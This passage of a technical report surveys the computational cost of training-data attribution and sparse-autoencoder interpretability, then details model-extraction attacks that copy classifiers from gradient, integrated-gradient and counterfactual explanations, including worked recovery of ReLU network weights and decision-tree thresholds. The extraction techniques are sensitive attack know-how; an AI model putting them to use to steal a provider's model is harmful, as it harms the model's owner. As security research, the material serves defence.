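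| Step | Term | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 6NT × n_train | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| Computing the documents' gradients | 6NT × n | 7.9 × 10²¹ |
| Projecting those gradients | 2kN × n | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Gradients and projections for 1,000 answers | 2N(3T + k) × n_test | 3.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The remaining terms are negligible, and the total is about 3.5 × 10²² operations. A provider that already has the model can skip the computation in the first row, but preparing the corpus still takes three and a half times as much computation as training did. Tracing each answer afterwards takes only about ten times as much computation as a forward pass over 2,048 tokens. These figures are estimates, because Khaddaj and colleagues didn't train a model of this size. They are several times higher if the method averages over several trained copies of the model to reduce noise.

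Projection takes most of the computation because every number in the gradient must be multiplied by k random numbers. LoGRA, a method from 2024, projects each layer's inputs and output gradients before multiplying them together, so it never forms the full gradient. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs and a 512-token document, LoGRA takes about half a billion operations to reduce the gradient to a 32-by-32 grid. Projecting the full gradient to the same 1,024 numbers would take about 140 billion. TrackStar, also from 2024, uses a similar projection, with adjustments for finding the documents that support a fact.

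*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the grid further by approximating it as the product of two lists, so a 32-by-32 grid takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, uses this format with the same sizes. On Apertus, a 70-billion-weight model, the smaller LoRIF index takes about 94 kilobytes per document, roughly 1.5 million times less than the full gradient.

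The next table gives the measured costs. A batch is 487 queries for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, and 1,000 queries for Apertus.

| Model and method | One-time preparation | Stored data | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, EK-FAC | 7 hours | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| GPT-2 small, LoRIF at its most accurate | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| Apertus 70B, LoGRA | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 18.1 minutes |
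| Apertus 70B, LoRIF with a small index | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 3.7 minutes |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF with a large index | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 14.1 minutes |

EK-FAC is slow here because it stores no gradients and recomputes them for each batch, but it is also the most accurate method in the test on GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues retrained that model on random halves of its data and checked whether each method's scores predicted how the loss would change. The rank correlation was 0.39 for EK-FAC, 0.34 for LoRIF and 0.31 for LoGRA at its best setting. Even EK-FAC's scores are far from a reliable account of how the data affected the model, and a provider that chooses a stored index gives up a little of that modest accuracy.

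Retraining Apertus many times would have been too expensive, so Li and colleagues trained it for one more step on the 48 documents with the highest scores and measured how much more probable the answer became. The gain was 0.18% with LoGRA, 0.26% with the small LoRIF index and 0.39% with the large one. They also had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the relevance of the top document from 1 to 5. On Apertus, LoRIF averaged 2.9 and LoGRA averaged 2.2.

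The Apertus index covers 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to follow instructions. At up to 512 tokens each, they total less than 2 billion tokens. A pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be at least 7,700 times as large. At the same rate, building the small index for that corpus would take about 160 years on the two processors that computed the gradients, or 12 days on 10,000 of them. The index would fill about 2.5 pebibytes (PiB, about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ bytes each). A large AI company could build and store it, but searching it would take about 20 days per batch on the original machine, so the company would also have to spread the index over many disks.

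Better software may lower these figures. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a library for this kind of tracing, runs on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries. It gains this speed without changing the scores by using, for each gradient, whichever of two exact representations needs fewer computing resources.

### Using a smaller model for the search

Searching the same 80 million documents with a 125-million-weight model takes 1/64 as much computation as with the 8-billion-weight model, according to the formula from Khaddaj and colleagues. The smaller model is a useful substitute only if both models learn similar things from the same documents.

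Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of 40 million to 760 million weights on ten different text collections. A collection that gave a small model a low loss on a test usually did the same for the largest model, even on some tests where the small model answered no better than chance. The agreement weakened on two of the six tests, both of factual question answering, when the small model had used 370 times less training compute.

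These experiments compare whole collections. Khaddaj and colleagues traced individual examples only in image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller matched the large model's behavior almost as well as the large model's own scores did, with a correlation of at least 0.19 compared with 0.21. For language models, they tested a related use, letting a small model's scores decide what a 760-million-weight model should train on. The benefit held until the small model had about a quarter of the large model's training compute, a much narrower gap than on ImageNet.

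When Grosse and colleagues traced answers to training documents, the documents found for their 810-million-weight model had matching phrases, while those found for the 52-billion-weight model had related themes. Tracing with a small model could therefore be good enough for choosing training data but still identify the wrong sources for a particular answer.

### Finding features inside a model

Other explanations describe what happened inside the model when it answered. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. Many researchers think the list is a sum of a few directions, each standing for a recognisable concept, called a feature.

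A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for these directions. It reads a list of activations x, converts it into a much longer list f(x) in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds x from the few that are not. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_0$$

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, the second term counts the nonzero entries, and λ sets how heavily they count. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). Describing them with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes two entries, 3 and 4. If the autoencoder has also learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), it needs only one entry, 5, and the penalty is smaller. The training doesn't name the directions. A person or another language model has to look at the texts that activate each one and work out what it stands for.

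The early autoencoders took little computation to train. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports training runs on 5 to 50 million lists of activations, each taking less than an hour on one graphics processor. A year later, in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) covered every layer of two of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 language models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and selected layers of a third with 27 billion. They trained more than 400 autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, and over 2,000 counting the versions with different values of λ. The project used more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or more than 6 × 10²² operations.

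### Storing activations or computing them again

An autoencoder trains on activations, which take up far more space than the text that produced them. *Llama Scope* (2024), a similar project on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, puts text at 2 bytes per token and the activations from one place in the model at about 8,000 bytes, 4,096 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations at higher numerical precision, and the activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in the 9-billion-weight Gemma model filled about 100 TiB. They collected activations at three places in each layer and saved about 20 PiB in all.

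The alternative to storing activations is to rerun the language model for each training run. For the 9-billion-weight model, a forward pass over 8 billion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. Training an autoencoder with 131,000 features on the resulting activations takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹, roughly a day on the eight chips that Lieberum and colleagues describe. Generating the activations therefore takes about three times as much computation as training on them. Lieberum and colleagues saved the activations because they wanted to train many autoencoders at the same place in the model and repeat runs with new settings. They calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

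*Llama Scope* generated activations as needed instead of storing them, because its storage and disk speed were limited. This reduces the demand on disks, and it wastes little computation if researchers know all their settings in advance and can train the autoencoders in parallel. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than a gibibyte of data per second to train a single autoencoder without delays, so slow disks can cancel the benefit of storing activations.

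Using a finished autoencoder takes much less computation than training one. At one place in the 9-billion-weight model, finding the active features among 131,000 adds about 5% to the computation of a forward pass. Tracing a circuit, or following how features in one layer give rise to features in later layers, needs autoencoders throughout the model. Running the 131,000-feature versions at all three places in all 42 layers takes about seven times as much computation as the forward pass. Running the 16,000-feature versions at all the same places takes slightly less than one forward pass, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately.

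A feature explanation omits whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Lieberum and colleagues measured this loss by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and recording how much worse it predicted text. Predictions worsened more when the rebuilt activations came from the main stream connecting the layers than when they came from the outputs of individual parts of a layer. Wider autoencoders did better at the same sparsity, but some of their extra features only subdivided features that narrower ones had already found. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether the features are the concepts the model uses, so a larger budget doesn't guarantee a more accurate explanation.

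### When the one-time cost pays off

Without an index of the training data, each search has to compute the gradients again. In the 8-billion-weight example, each such search would take 7.9 × 10²¹ operations, while building the index takes 2.8 × 10²², so the index saves computation from the fourth search onward. With LoGRA or LoRIF, it saves time from the second search, because nearly all of the 180 to 200 hours of preparation for Apertus goes into a pass over the documents that every search would need without an index. Someone who knows all the questions in advance can answer them in a single pass and doesn't need to store anything.

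The small LoRIF index, which is more compressed than LoGRA's, took six hours longer to prepare but saves about 14 minutes per batch, so it makes up the extra time after 25 batches, or 25,000 queries. The large LoRIF index needs 295 batches. These figures assume full batches. Even a single query has to read the whole index, and in a test on GPT-2 small, reading accounted for 96% of LoGRA's query time.

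A customer-facing service also has to compare tracing with other explanation methods. Preparing the 8-billion-weight model's corpus takes as much computation as about 840 million forward passes over 2,048 tokens. If the service explains a million answers, that is 840 passes per answer, close to the 1,000 that LIME needs for word scores. If it explains 100 million, the figure is below ten. However, the resulting index works for only one version of the model, so a provider that releases a new version every few months has only that long to spread the computation over explained answers.

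The computation needed to train autoencoders varies even more. The whole Gemma Scope project took as much computation as the 9-billion-weight model would use to read about 3.5 billion prompts of 1,000 tokens. A provider that needed only one autoencoder, at one place in the model, could produce the activations and train it with the computation used to read about 10 million such prompts. Spread over a million explanations, that is about ten forward passes per explanation.

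Autoencoders can also remain usable after a model is updated. Lieberum and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on the original 9-billion-weight Gemma model to the version fine-tuned for conversation. These autoencoders disturbed the fine-tuned model's predictions only slightly more than ones trained on it directly. Publishing autoencoders also spreads the cost of training them over many users. Gemma's weights were already public, so publishing its autoencoders revealed little that outsiders couldn't have computed, but publishing those of a secret model could help someone study or copy it.

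## Gradient explanations and the recovery of a network's weights

Returning an input gradient takes about as much extra computation as one more forward pass, so gradients are among the explanations that require the least computation. For a small network, they can also reveal the weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved this for one simple kind of network in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, then measured how much gradients help an attacker copy larger image classifiers. In their setup, the attacker chooses the inputs, and the service returns the output and the gradient but keeps the weights secret.

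The easiest target is a linear model, such as f(x) = 3x₁ − 5x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 always raises the output by 3, and raising x₂ by 1 always lowers it by 5, so the gradient is (3, −5) at every input. A single query that returns the gradient therefore gives the attacker both weights.

Logistic regression, which Tramèr and colleagues copied with d + 1 queries, is almost as easy. Squeezing the sum into a probability p multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), but the service also returns p, so the attacker can divide by that factor:

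$$w = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

If p = 0.8 and the gradient is (0.48, −0.8), the factor is 0.16 and the weights are again 3 and −5. For a model that takes 784-pixel images, one query that returns a gradient replaces 784 queries that don't.

### Regions where the gradient is constant

Milli and colleagues' proof concerns a network with one layer of h hidden units between its d inputs and its output:

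$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A_i \cdot x)$$

A_i is the row of d weights leading into unit i, and w_i is the weight leading out of it. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so when A_i·x is negative, unit i is off and adds nothing to the output or the gradient. The gradient is the sum of w_i A_i over the units that are on, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off.

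The inputs at which a unit switches form a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Together, the boundaries of all the units divide the possible inputs into regions, each with its own constant gradient. The network f(x) = 2 ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) has four:

| Region | Units that are on | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | both | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) |
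| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | the x₁ unit | 2x₁ | (2, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | the x₂ unit | −x₂ | (0, −1) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | neither | 0 | (0, 0) |

Anyone with this table can read off the weights. When x₁ turns positive, the gradient changes by (2, 0), whatever x₂ is, so one unit responds to x₁ with a weight of 2. When x₂ turns positive, the gradient changes by (0, −1), so the other unit responds to x₂ with a weight of −1.

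### Finding the boundaries and the signs

The attacker starts without the table and doesn't know where the regions are. The algorithm picks a random straight line through the input space and looks for points where the gradient changes. Suppose the points on the line are (t − 1, t + 3), with t running from −8 to 8. The gradient is (0, 0) at t = −8 and (0, −1) at t = 0, so there is a boundary between them. The gradient is still (0, 0) at t = −4 but is (0, −1) at t = −2, so the boundary lies between t = −4 and t = −2. Subtracting the gradient at t = −4 from the gradient at t = −2 gives (0, −1). A second search, starting from t = −2, finds the other boundary at t = 1, where the gradient changes by (2, 0).

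In a larger network, the search has to continue until the remaining stretch is too short to be likely to contain two boundaries, because subtracting across two boundaries would mix the weights of two units. Much of the proof shows that boundaries on a random line are rarely very close together or very far out. If the algorithm finds fewer than the expected h changes, it reports a failure, and the attacker can try another line.

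Each difference still leaves one thing open, which is the side of the boundary on which the unit is on. A change of (2, 0) fits 2 ReLU(x₁), which switches on as x₁ turns positive. It also fits 2 ReLU(−x₁), which has a gradient of (−2, 0) and switches off there. Milli and colleagues settle this with plain outputs. They write the network as a sum of both versions of every unit, with unknown multipliers:

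$$f(x) = p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1) + r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The outputs at (1, 1) and (1, 2) are 1 and 0, so 2p + r = 1 and 2p + 2r = 0, which gives p = 1 and r = −1. The outputs at (−1, −1) and (−1, −2) are both 0, so q and s are 0. The result is ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which is the original function with the 2 moved inside the ReLU. For h units, this step requires 2h outputs.

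### The number of queries

The algorithm recovers a functionally equivalent network with probability at least 1 − δ from a number of queries of order

$$h \log\frac{h}{\delta}$$

This bound does not depend on the number of inputs, d. The factor h comes from searching for h boundaries, and the logarithm comes from the repeated halving in each search.

For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, if the line is a billion times as long as the final stretch, each search takes about 30 halvings. The attacker then needs about 3,000 gradient queries, plus 200 outputs for the signs. Without gradients, any method needs at least on the order of dh queries (here 78,400), because the network has that many independent numbers and each output supplies only one. The same algorithm can run on outputs alone by raising each input slightly in turn to estimate the gradient, which takes 785 outputs per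 gradient and about 2.4 million in total.

The proof assumes that every row A_i has length 1, that no two rows lie along the same line and that the rows are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. Rescaling and merging units can usually satisfy the first two conditions. Linear independence is more restrictive because it rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs. The formula also has no constants added inside the units. The algorithm checks whether two gradients are exactly equal, and rounding can make that check give the wrong result. Milli and colleagues left open whether a similar result holds for networks with more layers.

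### Copying image classifiers by matching gradients

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues used a cruder method. They trained a copy, f̂, to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original by minimising

$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\ell\bigl(f(x), \hat f(x)\bigr)$$

where ℓ measures the disagreement between the two outputs and λ sets how much it counts. The attacker had up to 10,000 unlabelled images from the same collection as the original's training data. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of copy on outputs alone. The two attacks differ only in the gradients, so the gap between them is a fairly clean measurement of marginal leakage, with test accuracy as the measure of success.

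The experiments used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The convolutional networks in the table scan an image with small filters. VGG11 and ResNet-18 are deeper convolutional networks.

| Original model | Images | Queries with gradients | Queries without | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 times |
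| Convolutional, to 95% accuracy | MNIST | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 | about 100 times |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, to 75% accuracy | CIFAR-10 | not stated | not stated | about 10 times |

The saving shrank as the models became more complex. A good CIFAR-10 classifier is far more than 75% accurate, so the last row describes only the early part of the copying.

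Gradient explanations reduce the number of queries needed partly because each response contains many numbers. A gradient for an MNIST image has at least 784, one per pixel, so ten gradients provide at least 7,840.

Milli and colleagues also tried removing each of the attacker's two advantages in these experiments, which were knowing the type of network and having suitable images. When they queried the MNIST convolutional network with random noise instead of digits, ten gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 ordinary queries produced one with 71%. On the CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the accuracies were 50% and 11%, and guessing would score 10%. Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no real images, although the copies were less accurate than those made with real images.

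When the copy had a different architecture from the original network, the benefit of gradients varied. Copying ResNet-18 with VGG11 still took about a tenth as many queries with gradients as without them, but gradients helped very little in copying VGG11 with ResNet-18. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

Services often process gradients before showing them to users. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages their gradients, which tends to show more clearly which pixels mattered. Milli and colleagues averaged ten gradients per explanation, and the attack worked practically as well as it did without smoothing. They had chosen the amounts of smoothing to suit users, and they expected heavier smoothing to weaken the attack eventually.

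### Copying a classifier without any images

Random noise is a poor substitute for real images, and an attacker can do better by learning which artificial images to send. *MEGEX* (2021) describes an attack that does this with gradient explanations. The attacker trains a copy of the network and a generator that turns random numbers into images. The generator learns to produce images on which the copy and the original disagree, so the queries concentrate on what the copy still gets wrong. The copy learns to match the original on those images.

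To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement, L, changes with each pixel. By the chain rule, this is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f}\,\nabla_x \hat f + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f$$

The attacker owns the copy and can compute everything here except ∇ₓf, the input gradient of the original. An earlier attack, DFME, estimates this gradient by altering each image slightly and querying the service again. If the service returns the gradient as an explanation, the attacker doesn't need these extra queries, and the generator trains exactly as it would if the attacker had the original's weights.

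Oksuz and colleagues report results from the 2024 version of *MEGEX*, in which a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a larger ResNet-34 that had been trained on CIFAR-10. Without explanations, DFME reached 81.13% accuracy after 20 million queries. With gradients, the copy reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries and 91.61% after 20 million. At Google's former minimum price, 2.5 million queries would cost $1,250 and 20 million would cost $10,000. At a limit of 60 requests a minute, they would take 29 and 231 days respectively. An eightfold reduction in queries matters at this scale, but the attack is still much easier to notice than one that takes 100 queries.

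Processed gradients were much less useful to this attack. In a follow-up also titled *MEGEX*, Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 20 million queries against an original model that was 95.54% accurate. With SmoothGrad explanations, the copies reached about 40% accuracy when each explanation averaged one or ten gradients, and about 60% when it averaged 25. Averaging more gradients cancels more of the random noise, so the smoother explanations were more useful to the attacker.

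Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad made no difference to their attack, probably because the attack uses gradients differently from *MEGEX*. They trained the copy on real images, with the gradient as an extra target that helps even when it is approximate. In *MEGEX*, the gradient guides the generator, so an error in it makes later queries worse.

An attacker who ignored the explanations and used DFME could still expect about 80% accuracy, so SmoothGrad removed the advantage of having explanations but didn't otherwise protect the model. The attacks with processed gradients did worse than DFME because they relied on misleading information.

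Miura and colleagues also attacked integrated gradients, which Google Cloud's explanation service offered at the time. Their idea was to request explanations for an image x and for a copy that is brighter by a tiny factor, 1 + α. With a black image as the baseline, the two explanations differ only in the last short stretch of the path. With an exact integral, this gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i\bigl((1+\alpha)x\bigr) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\alpha} \approx x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

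and dividing by the pixel's value, x_i, gives the gradient. The copies nevertheless reached only about 40% on CIFAR-10. Miura and colleagues blame the depth of the network, which makes the regions of constant gradient too small for the method.

The poor result may also come from approximating the integral. The service in the experiment summed the gradients at 50 points, and the brighter image was brighter by only one part in 100 million. Such a small change will almost never move any of the 50 points into another region. If all 50 gradients stay the same, the left side of the formula returns the original explanation, and the attacker learns nothing new. The poor result may therefore reflect a weakness of this recovery method, and a better one could do more damage.

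The attacker's gain also depended on the images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad explanations worked about as well as raw gradients, while integrated gradients still failed. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, every method succeeded, even one that sent images from an untrained generator, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder classification tasks require more accurate gradients.

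### Obstacles in large language models

All of this evidence concerns image classifiers. The 13 extraction studies that Oksuz and colleagues collected up to August 2026 used images, tables or graphs, and none attacked a language model through its explanations. No published attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered a complete transformer from returned gradients.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of some OpenAI models from token probabilities, but saw no obvious way to extend their attack to other layers. They list five reasons the methods for recovering whole ReLU networks do not scale to commercial language models: token inputs, activation functions other than ReLU, components such as attention and normalization, the models' size, and the limited precision of their outputs.

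Tokens are an obstacle because a prompt can't contain a word a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". An attacker therefore can't estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly. If the provider returned gradients, the attacker wouldn't need to estimate them, but still couldn't search along a line for boundaries. Models that also accept images are more exposed in this respect because pixel values can change in small steps.

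Most language models also use activation functions other than ReLU. Common choices such as GELU and SiLU are smooth curves, so a unit switches on gradually and there are no regions of constant gradient to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) proposes to use the curvature instead. If a smooth function g replaces ReLU in the two-layer network above, the matrix of second derivatives is

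$$H(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\,g''(A_i \cdot x)\,A_i A_i^{\top}$$

The rows A_i are the same at every input and only their strengths change, so comparing H at several inputs can separate the rows. An attacker who received gradients could estimate H by subtracting the gradients at neighbouring inputs. This method is the closest that published work comes to a gradient-based extraction of a transformer, but it targets only the directions of the weights in the first layer of a feed-forward block, which is one component of a transformer layer.

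Attention and normalization (rescaling a whole list of numbers according to its overall size) cause a different problem. In both, a change in one number affects many others, so the output is no longer a simple sum of separate units. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied how to recover attention weights from plain outputs. They describe their setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications for real systems. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) covers several attention operations running side by side, as in real transformers.

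If a model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, the gradient for a 1,000-token prompt has 8.2 million entries. About 8,500 such gradients would contain as many numbers as a 70-billion-weight model has weights. Collecting that many numbers is less of an obstacle than solving for the weights. Carlini and colleagues note that production models are orders of magnitude larger than any network that earlier attacks recovered, and they mention three-layer networks with 100 units as typical of that research.

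Limited precision would interfere with subtracting gradients. Near 100, a common 16-bit number format can represent values only in steps of about 0.06. If a unit changed an entry of the gradient from 100 to 100.01, rounding would erase the change.

These obstacles apply to recovering weights, but training a copy to match gradients doesn't require ReLU units or a search for boundaries, so an attacker could in principle try it on a language model. The experiments on image classifiers give little reason to expect a large saving, since the advantage fell from about 1,000 times to 10 times as the networks became deeper. The copy would also need inputs that correspond to the original's, but two language models often divide text into different tokens and represent each token with a different number of values.

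The language-model interfaces described earlier return word scores, which contain much less information than gradients. Each score combines thousands of gradient entries into one number, so a 1,000-token prompt yields 1,000 scores instead of 8.2 million gradient entries. An attacker would need 70 million such prompts to receive as many scores as the 70-billion-weight model has weights.

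## Counterfactuals and feature scores as a way to copy a classifier

A rejected loan applicant can do little with an input gradient but can act on a counterfactual explanation, such as a higher income at which the bank's model would have approved the loan. The same explanation also helps an attacker copy the model. A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to another. A label shows only which side of the boundary an input is on, not how far away the boundary is. A counterfactual lies just across the boundary, so it also shows roughly where the boundary is.

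Feature scores measure how much each column of a table, such as age or income, contributed to a decision, just as word scores do for the words in a text. An attacker can use them to choose which inputs to try next. The experiments below tested both kinds of explanation in attacks on small classifiers of tabular data, such as credit and census records, not on generative models.

### Copying a linear model from one answer

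Suppose a model approves an applicant with features x₁ and x₂ when 3x₁ + 4x₂ > 10. An attacker who doesn't know these numbers asks about the point (0, 0), which the model rejects. The shortest path from (0, 0) to the boundary line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 runs at right angles to the line, in the direction (3, 4), and meets it at (1.2, 1.6), a distance of 2 away. An exact counterfactual is that point or one just beyond it.

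If x is the query and c is the nearest boundary point, every point y on the boundary satisfies

$$(c - x)\cdot(y - c) = 0$$

because the boundary is at right angles to the step from x to c. Here the equation becomes 1.2y₁ + 1.6y₂ = 4, and multiplying by 2.5 gives 3y₁ + 4y₂ = 10. The step gave the attacker the boundary's direction, and its endpoint gave the position. The copy makes the same decision as the original for every applicant. It may not give the same probabilities, because a model with the rule 6x₁ + 8x₂ > 20 has the same boundary even if its probabilities rise twice as steeply.

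An attacker who sees probabilities needs three queries to copy this model, by the d + 1 rule that Tramèr and colleagues used. An attacker who sees only labels could search each axis for the point where the decision changes. Halving the range from 0 to 10 ten times locates each point to within 0.01, so two features take about 20 queries and 100 features would take about 1,000. A single exact counterfactual is enough for any number of features if the attacker knows how the service measures distance.

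### What makes the answer less exact

Many search methods stop only when the model is fairly confident of the new class, so they overshoot the boundary. If the service returned (1.5, 2), the attacker would infer the boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12.5, which has the right direction but the wrong position.

People also prefer advice that changes few features, and a service can produce these sparse counterfactuals by minimising the sum of the changes instead of the straight-line distance. The smallest change by this measure is to raise x₂ alone to 2.5. The attacker learns that (0, 2.5) is on the boundary and that x₂ has at least as much weight as x₁, but doesn't learn the boundary's direction. A second query at (5, −5) returns (5, −1.25), and the line through these two points is the boundary. For a linear model with d features, the attacker generally needs d such points, so sparse answers slow the attack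 but don't prevent it.

A service may also return only plausible inputs as counterfactuals. If both features must be whole numbers, the approved applicant nearest to (0, 0) is (1, 2). Using that point in the formula gives the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, which has the wrong direction and position. The copy would reject an applicant at (4, 0), whom the original approves.

Another difficulty with neural networks is that their boundaries can curve. Even an exact counterfactual gives only the flat surface that touches the boundary at one point, which is a good copy near that point but may be a poor one elsewhere. Attackers therefore usually collect many counterfactuals and train a copy on them.

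### Training on queries and their counterfactuals

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) say their paper, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, is the first study of this attack. The attacker sends a set of records to the service, which returns a label and a counterfactual for each. The counterfactual belongs to the other class, so each query gives the attacker two labelled examples. The attacker then trains a neural network on all of them. The queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker can send them in one batch.

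The targets were small neural networks trained on three datasets. Those trained on Adult, a set of 48,842 census records, predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Those trained on COMPAS, a set of 7,214 records of offenders in Florida, predicted reoffending within two years. Those trained on Default Credit, a set of 29,986 records of credit-card users in Taiwan, predicted missed payments. The service used DiCE, which finds counterfactuals by approximate search. For one 33-year-old woman in Adult, a counterfactual combined a doctorate and a capital gain of $33,703 with one hour less work per week, though the reduction in hours was probably unnecessary.

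The table gives the fidelity of the copies when the attacker had real records from the same source as the training data. The ranges cover both attackers who knew the original's architecture and attackers who didn't. Knowing it made little difference when they had counterfactuals.

| Dataset | 250 queries with counterfactuals | 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 92% | 94–95% | 81% with 8,059 queries |
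| COMPAS | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% with 1,192 queries |
| Default Credit | 98% | 98–99% | 89% with 4,948 queries |

Knowledge of the data mattered more. On the Adult dataset, an attacker who knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related still reached about 93% with 1,000 queries. An attacker who drew random values from the possible range reached 84% to 86%.

The comparison with labels alone probably overstates the benefit of counterfactuals. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% of those in Default Credit didn't miss a payment. The label-only copies were 76.06% and 77.86% accurate, about what they would have scored by predicting the more common class for everyone. If they did that, the experiment compared counterfactuals with failed copies. An attacker might have avoided this failure without explanations, for example by giving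 the rarer class more weight in training.

Aïvodji and colleagues also let the service return three, five or seven different counterfactuals per query, as some tools do to give people a choice. Fidelity on Adult rose with the number of counterfactuals. Part of the increase may come from having more labelled examples, since a query with seven counterfactuals supplies eight examples instead of the two supplied with a single counterfactual. Even so, if a service limits requests, offering users more counterfactuals per query lets an attacker copy the classifier more closely with the same number of queries.

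### Correcting a shifted boundary

When a copy is trained on queries and counterfactuals together, its decision boundary tends to fall midway between the examples of the two classes, but the original's boundary is much closer to the counterfactual than to the query. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) calls this weakness decision boundary shift.

In the linear example, suppose the service overshoots the boundary and returns (1.5, 2) for the query (0, 0). A copy trained on these two points would tend to put its boundary through their midpoint, (0.75, 1), where 3x₁ + 4x₂ is 6.25 instead of 10. The query (−3, −4) leads to the same counterfactual, but the midpoint is then (−0.75, −1), where the sum is −6.25. The copy's errors therefore depend on where the attacker starts. These errors partly cancel with enough queries from different places, but the attacker has to pay for those queries.

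DualCF sends the counterfactual back to the service as a new query. If the service overshoots equally in both directions, it returns (0.9, 1.2) for (1.5, 2). These two points are equally far from the boundary, so their midpoint, (1.2, 1.6), is on it. The difference between the two points, (0.6, 0.8), has the same direction as (3, 4), so the attacker can again work out the whole boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough to copy any two-class linear model with 100% fidelity. They have no equivalent proof for nonlinear models. For those, DualCF trains the copy on the pairs of counterfactuals and leaves out the original queries.

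The DualCF paper tested its method on small neural networks trained on two synthetic datasets and three real ones, which contained about 20,000 credit records, 10,459 home-equity loans and 506 Boston housing records. It compared DualCF with methods that used only labels, from queries chosen at random or spread widely, and with Aïvodji and colleagues' method of training on both queries and counterfactuals. Averaged over 100 runs, DualCF and a variant that also kept the original queries had the highest fidelity on all five datasets when there were few queries, but the differences shrank as the number of queries grew. DualCF needs two requests for each starting point, and the paper appears to count starting points rather than requests, so some of DualCF's advantage may come from the extra requests.

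Raising the confidence at which the service stopped its search from 60% to 90% made little difference. Wang and colleagues explain that training pushes a network towards high confidence on nearly all its examples, so its probabilities rise steeply near the boundary and even a 90% counterfactual lies close to the boundary. On the real datasets, sparse counterfactuals did worse than those chosen by straight-line distance when there were few queries.

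### Recovering decision trees exactly

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so each of its boundaries is straight and involves a single feature. An exact counterfactual for a tree changes a feature only as far as a threshold, so the changed value reveals the threshold. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use these thresholds to recover a functionally equivalent copy of the tree. The method also works for random forests, in which many trees vote, because a single larger tree can represent the same decisions.

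Their algorithm divides the possible inputs into boxes. It queries the centre of a box and requests the nearest counterfactual inside that box. If there is one, the algorithm splits the box at the threshold it reveals and repeats the process on both parts. Otherwise, every input in the box has the same label, and the box needs no further queries.

Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, and the tree approves an applicant when x₁ is at most 0.7 and x₂ is above 0.4. The attack takes five queries:

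| Box | Centre | Label | Nearest counterfactual in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
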